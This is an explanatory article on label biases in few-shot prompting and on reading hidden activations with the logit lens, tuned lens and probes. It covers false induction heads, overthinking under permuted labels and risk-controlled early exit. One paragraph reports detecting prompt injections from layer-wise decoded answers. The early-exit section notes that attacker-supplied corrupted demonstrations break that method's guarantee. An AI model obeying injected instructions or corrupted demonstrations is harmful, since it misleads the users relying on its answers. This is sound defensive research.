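# Predicting in-context learning answers, errors and label biases from hidden activations

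## Few-shot prompts, hidden states and the biases that distort the answer

In-context learning means getting a language model to do a task by putting examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). To classify text, a user writes a few inputs with their labels, adds a new input without one, and checks which label the model gives the highest probability as the next word. Each labelled example is a *demonstration*, the new input is the *query*, and a prompt with a handful of demonstrations is *few-shot*.

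The technique spread after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, largely because making a new classifier requires only a new prompt. But the answers can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the query. *Beyond Performance* (2024) uses *label bias* as the general name for a model's tendency to put extra probability on some answers whatever the input is. Researchers can try to correct this by adjusting the output probabilities or by reading and changing the activations, the vectors that the model computes on its way to an answer.

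### A restaurant-review prompt

Take an invented prompt with four restaurant reviews and a query:

| Position | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soup came cold and nobody apologised. | negative |
| 2 | Best dumplings in town. | positive |
| 3 | Kind staff and a lovely terrace. | positive |
| 4 | We have already booked again. | positive |
| Query | The fish was dry and we waited an hour. | (should be negative) |

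Each example in the prompt is a review followed by the word "Sentiment:" and a label. The last review has no label, so the prompt ends after "Sentiment:" and the model has to supply the next word. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4, after rescaling so that the two sum to one. It answers "positive", but the correct label is "negative".

The *margin* measures how wrong an answer is. To get it, we subtract the wrong label's log-probability from the correct label's, using natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats. Here the margin is ln 0.4 − ln 0.6, or about −0.41. A negative margin means the answer is wrong.

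### From tokens to label logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that name the classes, here "positive" and "negative", are the label tokens. Some labels span several tokens. Guo and Yuan (2026) point out in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that a tokenizer may split "toxic" into "to" and "xic", and a script that matches only the first token will then misread correct answers.

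For every token the model holds a vector, the *hidden state*, and each layer adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token *i* at layer *l*, leaving out normalisation steps, as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *a* comes from the attention heads and *f* from the feed-forward layer. Researchers also call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can take it apart again and measure what each component put in. For classification the hidden state to watch is the one at the last token, the colon after "Sentiment", since the model computes the next word from there.

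An *attention head* copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, using four learned matrices. The query matrix (no relation to the query review) turns the current token's hidden state into a search vector, and the key matrix turns each earlier token's hidden state into a vector to match against it. The match scores, after scaling and a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to one), are the attention scores $\alpha$. The value and output matrices produce the content to copy. The head's output is then a weighted sum over positions *p*:

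$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p \cdot vo_p$$

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied this in Llama-7B and GPT-J (6 to 7 billion parameters), using the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar". In the heads that mattered most for the task, the content at a label's position carried the label, and the attention scores controlled how much of it reached the last token. If such a head had scores of 0.1 on "negative" and 0.3 on each "positive" in the restaurant prompt, it would copy nine parts "positive" to one part "negative".

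The *feed-forward layer* works on one token at a time. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, treat its output as a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Training fixes each feed-forward vector $v_i$ for good, and only the coefficient $m_i$ changes with the hidden state *x*.

After the last layer, the *output matrix* turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The *label logits* are the logits of the label tokens. The difference between two label logits equals the difference between the labels' log-probabilities, because the softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total. The margin in the restaurant example is therefore the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive", regardless of the other tokens' logits.

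### Majority-label, recency and vanilla label bias

Most work on label bias still starts from three definitions by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) in *Calibrate Before Use*. They tested GPT-3 at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the older GPT-2 on six text-classification datasets and on fact-retrieval and information-extraction tasks. The models and results are long out of date, but the design was good and later researchers have kept reusing it.

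The instability of few-shot prompting motivated Zhao and colleagues' work. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, reordering the same four demonstrations could move the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3% accuracy to 93.4%. One prompt with just two demonstrations scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first. Accuracy still varied with sixteen demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three tendencies.

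*Majority-label bias* is the tendency to answer with the most frequent label among the demonstrations. When the prompt contained more positive than negative reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter model mostly predicted "positive" on a test set that was half negative. The same bias explains why a single demonstration sometimes led to lower accuracy than none, since the model kept repeating the only label in its prompt. On DBPedia, a 14-topic dataset, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. On a fact-retrieval task, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, when only 24.7% should have.

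*Recency bias* is a model's tendency to answer with the label of the last demonstrations. Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones made the model strongly favor "negative", although the classes were balanced. Recency can also outweigh a majority label, as three positives followed by one negative produced nearly 90% "negative" predictions.

*Vanilla label bias*, which Zhao and colleagues called common-token bias, is a model's preference for certain label words whatever the prompt contains. On DBPedia, where all 14 topics are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The model tended to predict a label word more often if the word was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

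In the restaurant prompt, majority-label and recency bias both push towards "positive", and vanilla bias may well do so too, so we can't tell from the wrong answer which bias caused it. Moving the negative review to the end would make recency bias push against majority-label bias. A model like the small GPT-3 would then probably answer "negative", which is correct, but it would do so because of recency bias rather than the content of the review, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

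Recent evidence on recency bias is mixed. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts where seven of eight demonstrations had the wrong label for the query. Putting the one corrective demonstration last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting it first, where the restaurant prompt has its only negative review, had no effect. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, the false-positive rate changed with the label nearest the query, though sensitivity to the order of demonstrations faded quickly as their number grew. However, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that permuting twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, apparently because some components cancel a pull towards the last label. An unchanged mean can hide large swings on individual prompts, but this result does mean that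 recency bias can't be assumed to be constant across all models.

Majority-label bias seems more robust. *BiasICL* (2025) found it in models that read medical images. With the number of demonstrations held constant, "malignant" predictions rose roughly in line with the share of positive demonstrations. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), however, larger and instruction-tuned versions of a language model family depended less on the majority class in a four-shot SST-2 test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examines position bias more broadly and finds it mostly in models below 32 billion parameters, with models that reason at length before answering almost immune. Nearly everything known about how label bias works inside models comes from models below that size.

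Vanilla bias persists, but word frequency explains it poorly. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with eight demonstrations in alternating order, four per class. Four of the five still answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of film reviews from SST-2, although half the reviews were negative. The last demonstration was negative, so neither majority nor recency bias explains the lean. Across 14 cases where one label word was much more common than the other, the models favoured the more common one in 7, no better than chance. The model's own preference without demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction of the bias in 33 of 45 cases. The size of the effect calls for some caution because SST-2 is an easy dataset (the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.6% on it with four demonstrations) and Guo and Yuan used a single prompt template, which may account for part of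 the lean.

### Vanilla, context and domain label bias

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects by where they enter. A model computes the probability of a label name *y* given a text *x* and a context *C*, which consists of the demonstrations and the template around them. *Vanilla label bias* comes from the label name. *Context label bias* comes from the context and includes majority-label bias, recency bias and the effect of the template. The paper also identifies a new type, *domain label bias*, which comes from the text and occurs when the ordinary vocabulary of a task pulls the model towards one label.

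Their clearest case is a dataset of tweets with the labels "hate" and "neutral". They fed GPT-J random English words in place of a tweet, and it showed no preference. When they drew the random words from the dataset's own tweets, the probabilities became 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although a jumble of words expresses no hatred of anyone. They measure the effect as half the summed difference between the two conditions:

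$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{in-domain}})\right|$$

On a scale from 0 (no domain bias) to 1 (the maximum), the tweets score 0.45, assuming "no preference" means 0.5 for each label. Across 24 datasets, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on those with a large domain bias. Film reviews had little domain bias, and restaurant reviews may be similar, but that is an untested guess.

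*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a bias that the typology omits. This bias depends on the length of the label names and matters when labels have several tokens.

### Two meanings of calibration

Much of this literature calls the removal of label bias "calibration", a word that already had another meaning. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its chance of being right. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, for example, about 80 should be correct. Zhao and colleagues meant something closer to adjusting a kitchen scale so that it reads zero when empty, and they noted the difference.

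A model can have a label bias even when its confidence is well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose half the reviews are positive and a model answers "positive" to every one with confidence 0.51. Its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is completely biased toward one label. Another model might get 70% right with 99% confidence every time and err equally often on both labels, so its confidence is badly calibrated but it has no label bias. *Bias correction* is the clearer name for removing a label preference, and *confidence calibration* for matching confidence to accuracy.

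### Contextual calibration

The standard way to correct these biases at the output is contextual calibration, from the same 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. It relies on their observation that the three biases often simply shift the output probabilities. For one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 assigned such high probabilities to "positive" that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives, while raising the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

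Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any. The user keeps the demonstrations, replaces the query with a content-free input such as "N/A", and records the label probabilities $\hat{p}_{cf}$. An unbiased model would give 50/50. The correction then rescales the probabilities $\hat{p}$ of each real query:

$$\hat{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{cf})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

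The method divides each label's probability by its content-free probability and picks the label with the largest result. The softmax does not change which label is largest, so renormalising without it gives the same answer.

Suppose the restaurant prompt with "N/A" as its query gives probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". The dry-fish review had 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, which renormalise to about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "positive" to "negative", and the margin goes from −0.41 to +0.44.

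With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. Every query under that prompt shifts by about 0.85 nats towards "negative", so a positive review that scored 0.65 would also be wrongly flipped to "negative".

On the 2021 models the gains were often large. These are mean accuracies with four demonstrations, before and after correction, from Zhao and colleagues:

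| Dataset | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 59.1 → 79.9 | 93.6 → 94.3 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 43.3 → 71.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 |
| TREC (question types) | 25.8 → 38.6 | 60.2 → 69.7 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 61.0 → 66.0 | 84.6 → 86.9 |
| CB (entailment) | 43.5 → 54.2 | 45.2 → 60.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 44.0 → 54.5 | 58.7 → 60.4 |

The result depends on the choice of content-free input. With one demonstration on SST-2, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% using "N/A", to 69.1% using the word "the", and to 79.3% using a string of gibberish. Zhao and colleagues settled on averaging "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. Fei and colleagues later found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" alone tilted its answers on sentiment tasks further towards "positive", which is the wrong direction for the restaurant prompt.

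"N/A" also contains none of the task's vocabulary, so it cannot be used to measure domain bias. On three tweet datasets with no demonstrations, contextual calibration cut GPT-J's macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights all classes equally) from 56.0 to 30.9. Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with 20 random texts built from the dataset's own words, then divided by the average of the resulting probabilities. This raised the score to 65.9. Their variant, domain-context calibration, needs unlabelled texts from the task.

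Newer results for the original method are less favorable. Guo and Yuan found that it repaired only 16 of 45 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one label. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) also points out that a system that picks new demonstrations for every query has to estimate the bias again each time, which adds computation.

### What the output probabilities leave open

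Zhou and colleagues object that corrections of this kind adjust the output without explaining the internal causes of the bias. This matters in practice because, with two labels, the rescaled output amounts to a single number, and very different faults can produce the same 0.6 in the restaurant example. An attention head may be copying the latest label, or some feed-forward vectors may raise the score for "positive" in any prompt. The model may also have failed to encode dry fish as a complaint. In that case, it contains no right answer to recover, and a flip to "negative" would be correct only by chance.

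Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B eight demonstrations that all carried the wrong label. The model's output accuracy was 0%, but Liu could decode the correct label almost every time from the hidden states of layers 9 to 11, out of 16. On one task in the study, contextual calibration still left a gap of 40 percentage points.

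## Reading the model's answer at each layer

To find out where an answer goes wrong in a case like Liu's, researchers read off the top-scoring label after each layer and look for the layer where that label changes. They can do this in three ways, with the logit lens, the tuned lens or a trained probe, and these can give different results for the same layer.

### The logit lens, step by step

The *logit lens* applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. For a few-shot prompt with two labels, the procedure is:

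1. Run the model once on the whole prompt and save the hidden state at the last token after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved hidden state, then multiply by the output matrix to get logits for each layer.
3. Compute the margin at each layer from the two label logits.
4. Repeat for several hundred queries with known labels, and plot the share of positive margins against the layer number.

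If $h^\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the output matrix, then

$$\text{logits}^\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^\ell)$$

The model's real logits come from the same formula at the last layer. Because the hidden state is a running sum, using the logit lens at an earlier layer amounts to leaving out everything the later layers add.

At the last layer, the result must match the model's actual output. If it doesn't, the first thing to check is whether the normalisation was applied twice, because some libraries return a last hidden state that is already normalised.

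On the restaurant prompt, a 24-layer model might give a margin of −1.1 after layer 4, +0.6 after layer 14 and −0.41 at the end (these numbers are invented). Training fitted the output matrix only to the last layer, so either of the earlier margins could be meaningless. The positive margin at layer 14 therefore doesn't show that the model had the right answer there and then lost it.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that the middle layers of GPT-2 already gave sensible guesses at the next word. A network could instead rotate its hidden states at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its output unchanged but make the lens's readings meaningless. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 doesn't do this because its layers add to the hidden state rather than replace it, and because weight decay (a training penalty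 on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. Some answers still appear only in the very last layers, such as the rare word "plasma" when GPT-2 had to repeat it from earlier in a text.

### The tuned lens and trained probes

The logit lens works badly on several other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), the lens's top token for the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M was often the input token in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently put too much probability on some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the divergence between the lens's average distribution over tokens and the final layer's, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same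 family differ by only 0.0068 bits. In a classification task, such a bias could make every review look "positive" at some layer because of the lens rather than the model.

Belrose and colleagues give two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. Hidden states also drift, so the same information lies along different directions in different layers. Their *tuned lens* corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

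$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector stands in for the average of the missing additions, and the matrix converts the layer's hidden states into the form that the output matrix takes as input. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution on ordinary text. It takes 250 steps, and less than an hour for all layers on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards. Training uses no task labels, so the lens can't learn the classification task from them. A lens for LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, so a fine-tuned version may not need its own lens.

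A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states from one layer to predict the correct labels. It can pick up any direction that separates the classes, whether or not the model uses that direction. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Overthinking the Truth* that high probe accuracy is often easy to achieve, because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and many classification tasks are easy. High logit-lens accuracy implies that a probe would also succeed, but high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the logit lens would.

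| Method | What the user fits | What high accuracy at a layer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | The classes differ along the direction that the output matrix uses |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer, on ordinary text | A general-purpose translation is enough to make the answer readable |
| Probe | One classifier per layer and task, on labelled examples | The hidden state contains the label, though the model may not use it |

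### Correct and permuted demonstrations

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to study what happens inside a model when its demonstrations are wrong. They used 11 models with 0.4 to 20 billion parameters and 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, entailment and topic. Each prompt had up to 40 demonstrations, whose labels were either all correct or permuted so that every input from a given class carried the same wrong label. In a restaurant prompt, for example, every complaint would be labeled "positive" and every compliment "negative".

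An answer counted as correct if the probability of the correct label was above that label's median over the dataset. If the median probability of "negative" at some layer is 0.35, a complaint that gets a "negative" probability of 0.42 counts as correct, even though 0.42 is below one half. For *k* classes, the cut-off is the (*k* − 1)/*k* quantile. This method assumes balanced classes and corrects for label bias separately at each layer. The resulting curves therefore show how well each layer ranks the queries, and a layer may actually output the wrong label for a query that counts as correct.

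In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. After that, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. Halawi and colleagues call the layers where this happens *critical layers*, and identify them by finding where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it came at layers 13 to 17.

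They call the fall in accuracy after the critical layers *overthinking*. To measure it, they removed the late layers entirely, and then only the attention heads or only the feed-forward parts of those layers. These are the average accuracies in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late feed-forward layers |
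|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J (6B) | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, the clearest case, removing the layers after the 16th raised accuracy by 10 points when the demonstrations had permuted labels and lowered it by 1.5 points when they had correct ones. Removing only the late attention heads had nearly the same effect, while removing only the late feed-forward layers had almost none, so the damage in these layers comes from attention. Still, more than half of the harm from wrong demonstrations had already occurred by layer 16, since removing the later layers only shrank the gap between correct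 and permuted labels from 28 points to 16.

The results for the other two models in the table are much less convincing. GPT-NeoX gained 0.9 points, which is within the noise. Llama-2-7B, which isn't in the table, did better after 19 layers than at the end on all 14 datasets, but several of the other models showed the effect on only 11 of 16, counting two toy tasks. The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Of 15 templates for SST-2 film reviews, ten showed a rise and then a fall, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy regardless of the demonstrations. Without the median cut-off, the early layers were much noisier and sometimes no better than chance, though overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

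Halawi and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the label words matters by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, again with incorrect demonstrations. Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the early layers beat chance only with the meaningful labels. If the model were only learning a new code in which "positive" means bad, the choice of label words shouldn't have made this difference. The early answer seems to come from what the model learned about the label words in training, before the demonstrations override it, and nothing outside the prompt links a good review to "A". An early layer is therefore unlikely to provide a useful alternative to the final answer when the labels are arbitrary, although Halawi and colleagues ran this control on only one dataset.

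### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An *induction head* finds an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next. In a few-shot prompt, it can copy the label of a demonstration similar to the query. A *false induction head* copies wrong labels this way. It has to attend to labels, attend more to those of demonstrations from the query's class, and raise the probability of the labels it attends to.

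The *prefix-matching score* measures the first two of these properties. With *K* classes, and with $\alpha_i$ as the attention from the last token to the label of demonstration *i*, it is

$$PM = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \alpha_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \alpha_i$$

Suppose the query is a complaint and the prompt has two complaints and two compliments. A head with attention of 0.4 and 0.3 on the complaints' labels and 0.05 on each compliment's label scores (0.4 + 0.3) − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.6. A head that attends equally to all four labels scores zero, but only because the prompt is balanced. In the original restaurant prompt, with one complaint and three compliments, a head with attention of 0.2 on every label would score 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 without preferring either class. Averaging the score over balanced prompts avoids this problem.

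Halawi and colleagues computed the scores on a toy task, sorting words like "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. The scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. They then took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. On average across the 14 real datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. They chose the heads using only the toy task, so these heads seem to copy labels in general rather than in one dataset.

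To check the third property, they applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the mean difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

The ablation leaves about 60% of the gap unexplained, and it was less effective with milder errors, closing only 15% of the gap when half the demonstrations had wrong labels. Some of the responsible heads may be missing from the set of five. Zeroing can also disrupt the model in other ways, as Halawi and colleagues acknowledge. If a head's output is far from zero on average, later layers depend on that average, and removing it produces hidden states that did not occur in training. Replacing the output with its average avoids this problem and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.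 The 38.9% is therefore a rough estimate of what these heads contribute, and it could be too high or too low.

### Replications and early exit

Halawi and colleagues couldn't test BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens fails on them. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models and found the same pattern. On SICK, an entailment dataset with three labels, accuracy with incorrect demonstrations peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer and then dropped to chance. This shows that overthinking isn't just a quirk of the logit lens, although the peak was only about 10 points above chance.

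They also used the sequence of layer-by-layer answers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the input. On Pythia-12B, unusual sequences identified the attacks almost perfectly in five of nine tasks. A simpler method using hidden states from one middle layer did as well or better on all but one task, so decoding every layer may add little for this purpose.

If late layers do the damage, an obvious remedy is to stop before them. But stopping early on every prompt gives up some accuracy when the demonstrations are good, and users usually don't know which kind they have. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) address this in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. Their rule works as follows:

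1. From the middle layer onwards, compute the label probabilities with the output matrix.
2. At the first layer where the highest probability reaches a threshold λ, stop and give that label.
3. If no layer reaches λ, ignore the demonstrations and give the model's zero-shot answer, the one it produces without them.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of prompts with known answers. For each prompt, Wynn and colleagues take the error of the rule (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and subtract the error of the zero-shot answer. The result is +1 if the demonstrations spoiled a right answer, −1 if they fixed a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the risk $R(\lambda)$. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test picks a threshold $\hat\lambda$ such that

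$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where δ is the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. With ε = 0.05, the error rate may exceed the zero-shot error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

Learn-then-Test needs losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work clipped negative losses to zero, which discards every case where the demonstrations helped. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the tolerance, replacing each value *x* with (*x* + 1)/2, so a tolerance of 0.05 becomes 0.525. The guarantee still holds because rescaling doesn't change which of the two is larger.

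On eight classification tasks, with four Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and an equal mix of correct and permuted demonstrations, the rule's measured risk stayed within the tolerance. It also did so when the share of correct demonstrations varied from 10% to 95%. At ε = 0.05, the rule ran 53% fewer layers than the clipping method. This compares two early-exit methods, so it doesn't mean that the rule halves the computation needed to run the full model. On a question-answering dataset with a different model, the rule fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading context and 0.9% of those with helpful context. Among the misleading-context questions where it fell back, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time.

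The guarantee covers only the average increase in error across prompts. Suppose half the prompts have good demonstrations, which lower the error rate by 10 points, and half have bad ones, which raise it by 15. The average increase is 2.5 points, within a tolerance of 5, but users with bad demonstrations are still 15 points worse off. Wynn and colleagues found cases where the risk on incorrect demonstrations alone exceeded the limit, even with clipping. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same mix as the calibration set, which would be false if an attacker supplied only corrupted demonstrations.

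### Separability and alignment

Wynn and colleagues had to rule out exits in the first half of the layers because the models there were often confident in wrong answers. But a layer with poor logit-lens accuracy may still separate the classes. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* by Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) splits accuracy into two parts. *Separability* is how well any direction in the hidden state divides the classes, and *alignment* is how closely that direction matches the one the output matrix uses.

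For labels A and B, they define the separability along a direction *u* as the share of queries that fall on the correct side of zero:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{1}[u \cdot h_i \ge 0] + \sum_{i \in B} \mathbb{1}[u \cdot h_i < 0]\right)$$

$S^*$ is the maximum accuracy over all directions. The model's choice between the labels depends on the sign of $(E_A - E_B) \cdot h$, where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the output matrix's rows for the two labels. Since $E_A - E_B$ is one of these directions, the model's accuracy can't exceed $S^*$. It reaches $S^*$ when $E_A - E_B$ points along the best direction and no other word in the vocabulary scores higher than both labels.

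In this invented example, each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive", and the output matrix gives the second zero weight. There are equal numbers of complaints and compliments.

| Fault | Complaints | Compliments | Logit lens | Lens with median cut-off | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
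| Misalignment | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In both rows, the logit lens gives "positive" for every review. With label bias, the classes differ in the first number, so moving the cut-off to −0.5 corrects every error. With misalignment, they differ only in the second number. A probe can easily separate the classes in that case, but no adjustment to the label probabilities at that layer can. Later layers can still fix this by moving the difference into the first number.

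Yang and colleagues measured separability and alignment in seven models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, with eight demonstrations on six datasets. For separability, they trained a probe on half the hidden states and tested it on the other half. For alignment, they used logit-lens accuracy and several measures of how much the hidden states vary in the direction $E_A - E_B$. In Llama-2-70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off before alignment climbed. On SST-2, the main directions of variation decoded to irrelevant words at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most likely token.

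The demonstrations mostly affected alignment. Separability was almost as high without any demonstrations, even though accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#", the late rise in alignment was much weaker, which fits the poor early accuracy with the labels "A" and "B" in Halawi's control.

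They also traced each property to a type of attention head. A *previous-token head* attends to the token immediately before the current one. Induction heads, as above, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues zeroed the 10% of heads with the highest score for each type:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
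| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment, separability mostly intact |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |

A model that could only choose between two labels would get about half right by guessing, far more than the 2.50% reported without induction heads. Yang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the right label scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary, so without those heads the model must mostly be producing words that aren't labels. This scoring rule also affects the 80-point gap without demonstrations. Part of what they call alignment is learning which words count as answers, and comparing only the label logits would show smaller effects. Removing five heads from GPT-J may have reduced accuracy so little with correct labels because Halawi and colleagues compared only the labels and removed far fewer heads.

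The two studies suggest why wrong demonstrations lower accuracy in the late layers. Early layers separate complaints from compliments whatever the labels are. Induction heads then copy the demonstrated labels into the hidden state, along the directions that the output matrix uses. Copying wrong labels pushes the answer toward the wrong class, but it needn't erase the earlier separation, so a probe could still find the right class after the logit lens has stopped showing it. Yang and colleagues didn't test permuted labels, so this explanation is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. Because hidden states can hold information that the output doesn't reflect, researchers can flag likely errors by comparing a probe's prediction with the model's answer, or bypass the output matrix and assign each query to the class with the nearest average hidden state.

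### Telling a real early answer from a decoding artefact

High accuracy at an early layer is more informative than low accuracy. With balanced classes, a lens that always picks the same label gets 50%, so label bias alone can't explain accuracy well above chance on new queries. Accuracy near chance could mean that the layer hasn't separated the classes yet, that the lens is biased, or that the classes differ in a direction the output matrix ignores. The median cut-off reveals a biased lens, and a tuned lens or a probe can reveal class differences that the output matrix ignores.

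A reading from a single prompt doesn't have this protection. The margin of +0.6 at layer 14 in the restaurant example could be a real answer, or the lens could be biased towards "negative" for every review at that layer. The quickest check is to run the same demonstrations with many other queries and count how often each label wins at that layer. If "negative" wins nearly every time, the margin is almost no evidence that the model is responding to the dry fish. It also helps to look at the top token over the whole vocabulary. If that token is a copy of the input or an unrelated fragment, as in BLOOM, comparing two label logits far down the list is probably uninformative. High confidence doesn't show that a reading is correct, since the early layers in Wynn and colleagues' models were confident and often wrong. Those models also needed contextual calibration to keep accuracy and confidence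 stable from layer to layer.

The choice of layer can also create an artefact. The best of 30 layers on a small test set will look good partly by luck, so the layer should be chosen using separate data. Halawi and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same layer of GPT-J for every dataset. Their results varied so much between SST-2 templates that a result from a single template is also weak evidence.

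None of this shows that the model uses what the lens picks up. For that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output follows. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens. They define the influence of a direction *v* on a function *f* as

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

where *r* erases the direction by setting the hidden state's component along *v* to its average. They then erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the influence on the lens and the influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered to the lens without also mattering to the model.

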